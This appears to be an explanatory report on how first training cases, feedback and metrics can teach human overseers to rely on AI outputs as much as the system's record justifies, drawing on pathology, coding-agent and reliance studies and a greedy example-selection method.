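# Designing first interactions that teach overseers how far to trust an AI model

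## Why overseers trust AI systems too much or too little

Organisations increasingly let an AI system do a piece of work and have a person check the result. For example, a pathologist reviews the number a program computes from a tissue slide, or a programmer reads the code an agent writes before it goes into the product. Both are overseers, people who review, approve or monitor an AI system's outputs or actions and can reject or correct them.

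Overseers sometimes accept wrong outputs and sometimes reject correct ones. Designers have at least some control over an overseer's first encounters with a system, and it would be useful to know whether they can choose and arrange those encounters so that the overseer later relies on the system about as much as its record justifies. The question has some urgency because the EU's AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that such rules set out what overseers must be able to do but leave open whether people can actually do it at each decision.

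### A case from pathology

Before a laboratory runs certain genetic tests on a tumour, a pathologist estimates what share of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing needs about 25 percent. If the pathologist's estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample with too few tumour cells and get a false negative. People are not very good at estimating this share by eye, and software can be better.

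In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the tumour share in 20 images. Most of the experts had more than 15 years of experience. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again, but also saw an AI prediction for each one. The predictions came from a working detection model that was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially off on the rest.

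On average the AI helped. The experts' mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and from 15.3 to 12.2 on the images with a ten-second countdown. But when experts moved to the AI's side of the 25 percent line, they introduced more mistakes than they corrected. They made this move in 67 of 560 assisted estimates. In 29 of those cases it corrected a mistake, and in the other 38 the expert had been right two weeks earlier and ended up wrong. The study reports those 38 cases as a 7 percent rate of automation bias, which is within the range of 6 to 11 percent that an earlier review found for other medical decision aids.

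The same experts also trusted the AI too little. They seemed reluctant to accept predictions that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not the predictions were correct. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that automation bias was not the experts' main bias.

The 7 percent is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it depends heavily on how often the AI errs. In the lung-pathology trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Accuracy suffered in 32 readings, or 0.6 percent, and just 12 of them met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. This lower rate does not show that the lung pathologists were more careful than the others, since they saw far fewer wrong answers. The tumour-cell experiment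 also had no group that made the second round of estimates without the AI. A second unaided look would probably have moved some estimates across the line too, so the 38 cases may include some ordinary inconsistency.

### Trust and reliance

The experiment measured what the 38 experts did, not how much they trusted the AI, so it cannot show that too much trust made their estimates go wrong. In *Trust in automation*, a review that much later work builds on, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude: the belief or feeling that the system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, which for an overseer means accepting the system's output or not.

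Trust affects how much overseers rely on an AI, but so do time pressure, workload and self-confidence. A pathologist with four seconds left may accept a figure she doubts, while another who trusts the software may still override it because she trusts her own eye more. In the tumour-cell experiment, reliance on the same AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the prediction and 1 means adopting it outright.

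Questionnaires can even mistake good monitors of automation for poor ones. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 percent of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats over-reliance as a behaviour, regardless of how people feel about the system.

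Lee and See also proposed the aim of appropriate reliance, rather than more or less reliance. Their opening examples show why both too much and too little reliance matter. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Reliance is calibrated when it is high where the system is dependable and low where it is not. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects.

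An overseer who knows how accurate a system is overall may still not know when to trust it. Suppose a pathologist knows that the tumour-cell tool does well on about half the slides. That doesn't help her with the slide in front of her. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity. Trust is specific when it depends on what a system can do in a particular function or at a particular moment, not just on its general record. The corresponding behavioural skill is discrimination, the ability to tell the system's right outputs from its wrong ones.

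Rosbach and colleagues modelled each expert's final estimate as a weighted blend of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's earlier one, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of that gap may be an artefact, since experts who reassess a slide they judged badly will tend to get closer to the truth even without an AI. Still, the experts seem to have had some ability to tell when to rely on the AI, rather than accepting or rejecting its estimates at random.

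Overseers can discriminate between good and bad answers by judging the case itself, if they know the subject well enough. They can also use a mental model, their picture of what the system does well and badly. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe an accurate mental model as the first stage of trust in automation, because it lets the operator understand and predict what the system will do. Rosbach and colleagues trained the tumour-cell tool on one collection of breast-cancer images and tested it on slides from three collections, one of them of colorectal cancer. They attributed its uneven accuracy to differences between the collections. An expert who knew this and could recognise unfamiliar-looking slides would have had reason to check some predictions more carefully than others.

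### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice (a commission error) or to miss a problem the system fails to flag (an omission error). The 38 overturned estimates are examples of commission errors. The *Royal Majesty* is a fair example of an omission error, as the automation gave the crew no reason to act and nobody did.

Complacency means checking a system's work less than its error rate warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. The system's repeated success also seems to contribute. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job,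 then I become mindless."

Checking less is sometimes sensible. Reading every line from an agent that has been right fifty times in a row is a poor use of time, and several of the interviewees deliberately checked less when little was at stake. This becomes complacency only when overseers check less than the error rate justifies, but overseers who have stopped checking are badly placed to find out what the error rate is.

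Dissanayake and colleagues then ran a controlled study in which 36 people worked on programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent returned correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code with a silent defect that passed them. People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. They missed them either because their own checks were too generic to expose the problem or because they misread the evidence. If that pattern holds in ordinary work, overseers mostly learn about the errors that are easy to see, and so will overestimate the system's reliability. A designer who already knows the right answers can show them the errors that are hard to see.

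Large language models make checking harder. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the models state false things in the same fluent, confident prose as true ones. An answer can also be partly correct, so accepting or rejecting all of it would be a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues add that when agents ask permission at every step, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

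Ibrahim and colleagues say people can rely on AI too little because they overestimate their own ability, still distrust it after past errors or feel uncomfortable with automation in general. In the tumour-cell experiment, more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, which protects them from its bad predictions but can also lead them to disregard its good ones.

### What an onboarding sequence consists of

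An onboarding sequence is the planned series of instructions, practice cases and feedback that an overseer receives before starting real work with a system. Without one, overseers learn how far to trust the system from whatever cases come in during their first week of real work. They also arrive with expectations. Lee and See note that initial trust comes from experience in similar situations, and that reputation and gossip can shape it before a person has used the system.

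In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues gave the experts only a short training session, with three images set aside to familiarise them with the interface and the task. That was reasonable for a study of how bias arises, but a designer could change a good deal about this preparation.

The designer can choose which cases to show. Three slides on which the detector does well would give overseers a different impression of it than three on which it fails, and neither set would show that its accuracy varies with the source of the image. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training that includes cases where the answer is known to be wrong, but a trainer still has to decide how many to include and which errors to illustrate. The designer also chooses the order, and can start the same ten slides with the detector's successes or its failures. In the instructions,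 the designer can state the tool's accuracy, describe where it fails, or ask the overseer to commit to an estimate before seeing the prediction. The designer can also reveal the true tumour share after each decision. If this feedback is withheld, the overseer may finish practice without knowing which predictions were wrong.

### First impressions and the open question

The idea that the order of evidence affects judgment is much older than AI. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when early evidence influences a judgment more than its content warrants, and a recency effect when late evidence does.

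In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) read 34 people six words describing a person: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Another 24 people heard the same words in reverse order. The first group mostly imagined an able person with some shortcomings, while the second mostly imagined someone whose problems hampered his abilities. The words in the middle also changed meaning, so that "impulsive" counted in the person's favour in one order and against him in the other. Asch thought the first words set a direction and people then fitted the later ones to it.

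The effect was not universal. When Asch had another 24 people hear both orders, 14 said their impression had changed and 10 said it had not, some of them because they had waited for the whole list before forming one. In a follow-up, he ended a flattering list with the word "evasive". Some listeners played down the word, while for others it undid the whole impression, an extreme recency effect. Later support for primacy is modest. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, which records attempts to replicate Asch's paper, lists three. Two appear to concern his separate finding about the words "warm" and "cold". The third, by Sullivan in 2018, concerns order and found a small primacy effect.

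Anchoring is the tendency of a first piece of information, such as a number, to pull a later estimate toward it. It can act within a single case, when the overseer sees the AI's figure before forming a view, whereas primacy in onboarding would act across cases, on the overseer's belief about the system. Rosbach and colleagues report anchoring in their data. Across all estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own had 0.55. These weights alone are weak evidence of bias, because someone sensibly averaging two equally good opinions would produce similar ones. The weight of 0.30 that experts gave the AI's worse predictions is stronger evidence, though a careful person who couldn't tell which predictions were worse would also give them some weight.

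Asch showed that order changed people's impressions, but there was no real person against whom to check which group was more accurate. An overseer's impression can be checked against the system's actual reliability. Some experiments have found that people's first experiences with a system affect how much they rely on it later, but there is little evidence that designers can use those experiences to make reliance accurate. Training that only makes overseers warier will lead them to reject more right outputs as well as more wrong ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, describes one such case, a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues in which an exercise designed to expose a model's weaknesses lowered people's reliance overall without making it more accurate. It remains an open question whether a first set of cases can teach overseers which outputs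 to doubt.

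## Setting the target: what correct reliance is and how to measure it

A fair measure of reliance counts what overseers do with correct outputs as well as the errors they catch. If only caught errors count, an exercise that makes overseers warier will look like a success. Each output has four possible results.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Good work used | Good work discarded (under-reliance) |
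| **Output is wrong** | Error let through (over-reliance) | Error caught |

The over-reliance rate is a share of the bottom row, and the under-reliance rate is a share of the top row. Neither rate depends directly on how often the AI is wrong, whereas the 7 percent in the tumour-cell experiment does.

A designer needs both rates because either one alone is easy to bring down to zero. An overseer can avoid discarding good work by accepting everything, or avoid letting errors through by rejecting everything. Neither approach adds anything, but in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe the person's ability to complement the system as the central promise of keeping a person in the loop.

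### Suspicion and discrimination

Even when both rates are known, it can be hard to tell whether one overseer is more discerning than another or just more suspicious. Signal detection theory, a model from the psychology of perception, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

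In this model, an observer has some amount of evidence in each case and responds when it exceeds a threshold. For an overseer, the evidence is how suspicious an output looks. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some correct outputs look odd. The overseer rejects any output that looks suspicious enough to exceed their threshold.

Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and F the share of right outputs that they reject. The usual formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) also uses, are:

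d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. An overseer with a high c rejects only what looks very bad.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Overseer A rejects 40 percent of the wrong outputs and 2 percent of the right ones. Overseer B rejects 80 percent of the wrong outputs and 17 percent of the right ones.

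| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (of 50) | 20 | 40 |
| Errors let through | 30 | 10 |
| Right outputs discarded (of 950) | 19 | about 162 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 20% |
| Under-reliance | 2% | 17% |
| Discrimination (d′) | about 1.8 | about 1.8 |
| Criterion (c) | 1.15 | 0.06 |

B catches twice as many errors as A but is no better at telling errors from correct work. z(H) and z(F) are −0.25 and −2.05 for A, and 0.84 and −0.95 for B, so d′ is about 1.8 for both. B rejects more readily, and A would get the same results with a lower threshold for rejection.

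Whether an organisation should prefer A or B depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. B catches 20 more errors than A but discards roughly 140 more right outputs, or about seven for each extra error caught. B's threshold is therefore better only if an error that gets through does more than about seven times as much harm as a discarded right output. Plain accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it counts both mistakes equally. A makes 49 wrong decisions and B about 172, while someone who approved all 1,000 outputs without reading them would make 50.

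Better discrimination eases the trade-off. An overseer C with a d′ of 2.8 could catch 80 percent of the errors, as B does, while discarding only about 24 right outputs. Training that turns A into C improves A's ability to tell good outputs from bad, whereas turning A into B only moves a threshold. That ability depends partly on whether overseers notice the relevant cues. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poor interfaces, too little time and gaps in training among the reasons they may miss them.

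Real people can be much less discerning than A and B. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent of the time if it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of only about 0.4. This is low, though it isn't directly comparable with the 1.8 above because it leaves out every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

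Berger and colleagues also show that moving the threshold alone is sometimes worthwhile. In one dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87 percent accurate and people working alone were 51 percent accurate. People would have done much better by accepting more of the AI's advice, even without getting better at telling good advice from bad. On a set of book reviews, people scored 88 percent and the AI 84. People's threshold was already close to neutral there, so the room for improvement was in discrimination.

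A threshold can also move in ways that a designer who looks only at accuracy would miss. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Those who received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time needed less evidence to say a theme was present than those without AI, but neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. In two of the three groups that received recommendations, the threshold also dropped between ten practice trials with feedback and ten test trials without it. The signal in this study was the theme rather than an AI error, and ten trials per person is not many.

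### Accepting 90 percent of a 90 percent accurate system

Reliance can be poorly calibrated even when people accept a system's outputs about as often as the outputs are right. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 outputs right and an overseer accepts 900 of the 1,000 at random. On average, the overseer accepts 810 right outputs and 90 wrong ones, and rejects 90 right outputs and 10 wrong ones. Over-reliance is 90 percent of wrong outputs, under-reliance is 10 percent of right outputs, and d′ is zero. The overseer makes 820 correct decisions, compared with 900 if they had accepted everything.

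Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) state in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if an AI's errors are random and undetectable, people should always follow the AI if it is more accurate than they are overall, and never follow it if it is less accurate. Case-by-case judgment can help only if the errors have a pattern people can recognise.

Overall scores can mislead in a similar way. When a system is usually right, accepting more of its outputs raises the share of correct decisions even if people can't tell which outputs are wrong. This may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where adding explanations to AI advice improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations did not affect acceptance measurably differently when the advice was right than when it was wrong. People overrode 40.0 percent of the wrong advice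 without explanations and 37.7 percent with them.

### When a check pays

Overseers also have to decide which outputs to examine in the first place. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, q the chance that a check would catch the error, L the loss avoided by catching it, and k the cost of the check. Accepting the output unchecked costs p × L on average. Checking it costs k, plus p × (1 − q) × L for the errors that the check misses. Subtracting one from the other shows that the check pays when:

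p × q × L > k

If a system is wrong 5 percent of the time, a check catches 80 percent of errors, and a missed error takes 300 minutes to repair, the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 300 = 12 minutes. It is worth doing if it takes less than 12 minutes. A check that catches 40 percent of errors saves only 6 minutes.

This leaves out false alarms. If the overseer also rejects 17 percent of right outputs, as B does, and each takes 30 minutes to redo, the false alarms add an average of nearly 5 minutes per output. The check is then worth doing only if it takes less than about 7 minutes.

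The rule defines complacency more exactly, as skipping checks that would save more time than they take. It also shows why an average error rate is a poor basis for deciding what to check. Suppose 8 of the 50 errors in 1,000 outputs fall among 800 routine cases and the other 42 among 200 unusual ones, and each check takes 10 minutes. Ignoring false alarms, checking all the routine cases takes 8,000 minutes and saves 1,920, while checking all the unusual ones takes 2,000 minutes and saves 10,080. An overseer who knew only the 5 percent average would check everything. If each check took 15 minutes, the same overseer would check nothing, although checking the unusual cases would still save far more time than it took.

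A region is a describable group of similar cases on which the system is about equally reliable, such as the unusual cases here. Knowing the regions helps an overseer estimate p more accurately. Knowing what the errors look like raises q, which matters because a check that can't find an error is useless however likely the error is. Some programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study relied on such checks.

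People seem to do a rough version of this calculation already. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes evidence that people over-rely less when the benefit of a correct answer is large. For example, people might check an email to their boss more carefully than a label for the mood of a tweet.

### Starting from the overseer's own answer

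An overseer who accepts a right output may have recognised that it was right, or may have had the same answer in mind all along. Schemmer and colleagues separate these cases by having people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. They set aside the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two shares from the others:

- **Relative AI reliance:** when the person was wrong and the advice was right, how often the person switched to the right answer.
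- **Relative self-reliance:** when the person was right and the advice was wrong, how often the person kept the right answer.

A perfect judge of advice would score 100 percent on both shares. Ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use this approach, and another ten use the ordinary rates of over- and under-reliance. The two approaches differ when a person and the AI make the same mistake. This counts as over-reliance under the ordinary rates, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because the AI didn't change the person's mind.

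Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, using reviews chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. People switched to right advice in 29.59 percent of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 71.87 percent, so they gave in to wrong advice about 28 percent of the time. Someone who switched in three cases out of ten, whatever the advice, would get almost the same scores. The high resistance therefore doesn't show on its own that people could recognise wrong advice, though Schemmer and colleagues took it as a sign that they could.

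A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. They switched to right advice more often (38.87 percent of cases) and resisted wrong advice about as often (69.45 percent). This is better evidence that people were telling right advice from wrong, although the increase only just reached statistical significance and the group's final accuracy was 56 percent.

Asking for a first answer also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues note that it may reduce over-reliance, and that people may cling to the answer they gave. Many jobs also have no first answer to collect. For example, a programmer who reviews an agent's code hasn't written her own version. In these cases, designers can use planted errors, which are known wrong outputs inserted to train or test an overseer, and count how many the overseer accepts.

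Reliance on a long output should be measured in parts, because an overseer may keep most of a text and correct one sentence. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's answers while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip. They measured over-reliance by how much of the false material influenced people's final submissions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using planted errors to plot how often people rely on answers against how often those answers are correct.

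### Relying too often or in the wrong cases

All the rates so far count mistakes equally, regardless of how serious each one is. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead measure the loss that results. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI when it disagrees with the person's own answer. They compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers and always picks the answer with the higher expected score.

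The gap between the two scores has two parts. To separate them, Guo and colleagues imagine a decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but can choose the best cases for doing so. The reliance loss is how far this decision-maker scores below the ideal one, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is how far the real person scores below this decision-maker, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

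Suppose that always following the AI scores 70 points, always following the person scores less, and the ideal decision-maker scores 90. Good judgment could add at most 20 points. If the real person scores 75 and the constrained decision-maker scores 88, the reliance loss is 2 of those 20 points and the discrimination loss is 13. Persuading this person to accept more or fewer outputs could recover at most 2 points.

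Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations of the AI's answers had not improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the performance loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main benchmark probably exaggerates that loss, because Guo and colleagues calculated it from the same data, which gave the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight. They report that a more conservative benchmark led to the same conclusions.

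They also reanalysed an experiment in which the AI was far better than the people at spotting fake hotel reviews. Even the ideal decision-maker gained little over someone who always followed the AI. A designer who tested an onboarding sequence on such a task would see almost no benefit from people getting better at telling when the AI is right and when it is wrong, however good the training was.

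### What trust ratings can add

Asking people how much they trust a system is much easier than planting errors, and their answers carry some information. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire were more likely to follow an AI's advice, with a correlation of 0.425, or about 18 percent of the variation. But people who follow advice more often don't necessarily follow it in the right cases. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its right answers but also less likely to resist its wrong ones.

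*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tracked how people's trust in an AI changed as they each worked through 30 problems. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed written cases. For each problem, participants gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

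When participants disagreed with the AI on a problem, their trust after the previous problem predicted whether they accepted its answer. Across the three versions of the study, trust correlated with over-reliance at 0.50 to 0.78 and with under-reliance at −0.74 to −0.90. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent when it was higher.

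These correlations are so high partly because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the decisions by trust rating and compared the groups, which averages out most of the differences between individual decisions. The correlations would be much less useful for predicting what one doctor will do with one diagnosis. The study also didn't assign trust levels at random, and habitually trusting people supplied more of the high-trust decisions. Even so, higher trust went with accepting more right answers and more wrong ones, as we would expect from a shift in threshold. A trust rating may therefore give a designer a rough idea of an overseer's threshold, but it can't replace measuring discrimination.

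Srinivasan and Thomason then used the ratings to decide when to intervene. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer, and under-reliance in those cases fell by 13 to 31 percent. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why it might be wrong, and over-reliance in those cases fell by 10 to 23 percent. Giving the reasons every time worked less well.

The sum of over- and under-reliance also fell, by 9 to 38 percent, so the drop in one error was larger than any rise in the other. This doesn't show that people became more discerning, because moving very trusting or very distrustful people towards a neutral threshold would reduce the sum even if they had learned nothing about which answers to doubt. Overseers A and B, for example, have the same d′, but A's two rates add up to 62 percentage points and B's to 37.

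## Choosing which examples to show

An onboarding sequence may have room for ten cases, while the system will handle thousands. The overseer therefore has to learn something from each of the ten about cases she hasn't seen.

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) built a simple model of how a person learns when to use an AI. They then used an algorithm to search for the examples that would help that simulated person most.

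### How the imaginary overseer learns

For each case, the overseer in the model either uses the AI's answer or gives her own. Teaching changes only her decision about when to use the AI, and her skill at answering alone stays the same.

Before any teaching, the overseer follows a prior rule, such as using the AI whenever she is unsure of her own answer. Each teaching example adds a memory, which holds the example, the better choice on it (use the AI or answer alone) and a radius, which is how similar a new case must be for the memory to apply. When a memory applies, she makes the choice it holds. If several apply and their choices differ, the ones more similar to the new case count for more. If none applies, she follows her prior rule. Mozannar and colleagues based this nearest-neighbour model on research suggesting that people make decisions by recalling similar experiences.

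An overseer does best on a case by relying on whichever has the lower expected loss, herself or the AI. The better choice therefore depends on her as well as the AI. If both would get the case wrong, it makes no difference whose answer she uses.

### Picking examples one at a time

The algorithm needs a collection of cases with known answers that the AI did not train on. Let L(D) be the number of wrong final answers the imaginary overseer gives after learning a set of examples D. The algorithm starts with D empty, tries every case with every possible radius, and adds the pair that lowers L(D) the most. It repeats this search until D has as many examples as there is time to teach. Computer scientists call this a greedy method because it takes the biggest immediate gain at each step.

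A consistency condition limits the radius. At least a share α of the cases inside it must have the same better choice as the example. When α is 1, the lesson has no exceptions among the known cases.

The method is easy to run by hand on a small invented set. Suppose eight pathology slides are numbered from the palest stain (1) to the darkest (8), and slides with neighbouring numbers look most alike. On each slide, exactly one of the AI and the pathologist gets the answer right.

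| Slide | Who is right | What she does before teaching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Uses the AI | Right |
| 2 | Pathologist | Uses the AI | Wrong |
| 3 | Pathologist | Uses the AI | Wrong |
| 4 | Pathologist | Uses the AI | Wrong |
| 5 | AI | Uses the AI | Right |
| 6 | AI | Answers alone | Wrong |
| 7 | AI | Answers alone | Wrong |
| 8 | Pathologist | Answers alone | Right |

She starts with five mistakes. With α set to 1, slide 3 can have a radius of one step, which covers slides 2, 3 and 4. She should answer alone on all three, so teaching slide 3 corrects three mistakes. Slide 6 with the same radius covers slides 5, 6 and 7 but corrects only two mistakes, since she already uses the AI on slide 5. Slides 2, 4 and 7 are each next to a slide where she should make the opposite choice, so they cover only themselves and correct one mistake each. Slides 1, 5 and 8 correct none. The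 algorithm picks slide 3, which leaves two mistakes.

In the next round, showing slide 2 or 4 would correct no further mistakes, showing slide 7 would correct one, and showing slide 6 would correct both that remain. The algorithm picks slide 6, and the pathologist now makes the better choice on all eight slides.

A designer who collected only the AI's errors would have chosen from slides 2, 3, 4 and 8. Showing slide 8 would not have helped, because the overseer already answers it without the AI. The designer would also have missed slide 6, which teaches her to use the AI more.

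How broadly she applies the lesson from an example matters as much as which example she sees. If she draws a broader lesson from slide 3 and answers alone on slides 1 to 5, she corrects three mistakes but makes two new ones.

### What the guarantee assumes

Trying every possible set of examples soon becomes impractical. Mozannar and colleagues proved that a general version of the problem, finding the smallest set that brings the loss below a given level, is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large instances quickly. The greedy method is a shortcut, but when α is 1 it comes with a guarantee:

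L(∅) − L(greedy) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × [L(∅) − L(best)]

Here L(∅) is the loss before teaching and L(best) is the loss after teaching with the best possible set of the same size. Since 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, the greedy set reduces the loss by at least 63 percent as much as the best set would. If the best ten examples would prevent 100 mistakes, the greedy ten would prevent at least 63.

The proof depends on diminishing returns. An example added later never corrects more mistakes than it would have earlier, because other lessons may already cover some of its cases. This holds only if lessons never contradict each other, which is why α has to be 1.

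The proof also assumes that the overseer adopts exactly the radius she sees and judges similarity as the algorithm does. The designer has to know how often the overseer errs on each kind of case, and the guarantee covers mistakes only on the collection that supplied the examples. So the guarantee shows that the search is efficient, but it doesn't establish whether a real person will learn the lessons.

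Mozannar and colleagues used simulations to test what happens when some of these assumptions fail. One simulated overseer was more accurate than the AI but relied on it too much. Without teaching, her accuracy was 16.7 percentage points below what perfect reliance would have achieved. Thirty well-chosen examples cut the gap to 6.4 points. The gap after teaching was 6.9 points when the algorithm didn't know her prior rule, and 9.7 when she learned each radius imprecisely. When the algorithm didn't know which cases she would get wrong, the gap was 13.5 points, so most of the benefit was lost. A designer should therefore measure what overseers get wrong on their own before choosing examples. Rough estimates are enough, since estimates of the overseer's error rates could be off by up to 25 percentage points with no noticeable loss.

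Another simulation, on sorting small images into ten classes, suggests that the careful search is most useful when only a few examples can be shown. Four examples from the algorithm raised accuracy from 91.0 to 96.3 percent. With fourteen examples, a much simpler method that picks typical cases from across the collection did just as well, at 96.5 percent.

### Four teaching stages and a first trial

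Once the algorithm has picked the examples, someone has to teach them. Mozannar and colleagues used four stages for each example:

1. **Attempt.** The learner works on the case as she would in real use, and either answers it or hands it to the AI.
2. **Feedback.** She sees the right answer, the AI's answer and what she should have done.
3. **Contrasting examples.** She sees two similar cases from the edge of the region, which call for opposite choices, along with words typical of the region. For slide 3 above, the contrast could be slides 4 and 5.
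4. **Written rule.** She writes a sentence describing the region and what to do there.

They tested the method with online workers who answered questions about pairs of Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics, such as politics or soccer, and always wrong on the others. Fifty people went through nine teaching examples and then answered 15 test questions without feedback, with their own rules still on the screen. On each question they could write an answer or press a button to let the AI answer, but they couldn't see the AI's answer first.

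Another 50 people received no teaching, but they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The score was F1, which goes up to 100 and measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.

| | Taught, AI answer hidden | Untaught, AI answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Overall F1 | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| F1 when answering alone | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| F1 when using the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |
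| Share of questions given to the AI | 55.2% | 48.9% |

Overall, the two groups did about equally well. The taught group did better on the questions they answered themselves but also handed the AI more questions that it got wrong.

It is hard to say how much the teaching helped, because only the untaught group saw the AI's answers, and no group went without both the answers and the teaching. The untaught group could reject an answer that looked implausible. They could also press the button when the AI's answer matched their own, simply to save typing, as Mozannar and colleagues suggest. That habit would raise their score on the questions they gave to the AI and probably lower it on the rest, because the questions they still answered themselves would be harder. Some of the difference between the last two F1 scores may therefore have nothing to do with teaching.

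A third group of 50 gives a fairer comparison, because they couldn't see the AI's answers either. They learned from examples that an older method selected, with important words highlighted but without the contrasting cases or the description of the region. Their overall F1 was 52.9. Only 14 of them wrote accurate rules, compared with 25 of the 50 who had the four-stage teaching.

Even so, half the people in the main group did not learn the lesson. An example of an accurate rule was "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants." Fourteen people wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature. One of them decided that the AI was bad at "multi-faceted questions about continental species". Another 11 wrote something irrelevant.

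People with accurate rules scored 62.8 overall, and the others scored 53.5. The rules may have helped, though people who work out an accurate rule are probably already more careful readers. People with accurate rules still scored only 53.4 on the questions they gave to the AI. Since the AI was perfect on some topics and always wrong on the rest, someone who always followed accurate rules would have scored much higher. They evidently didn't always follow their rules, or didn't recognise when a rule applied.

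### Finding and describing regions with software

Half the learners couldn't work out the rules for themselves, so in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used software to write them. Their system, IntegrAI, looks for regions where people's existing habits with the AI cause mistakes.

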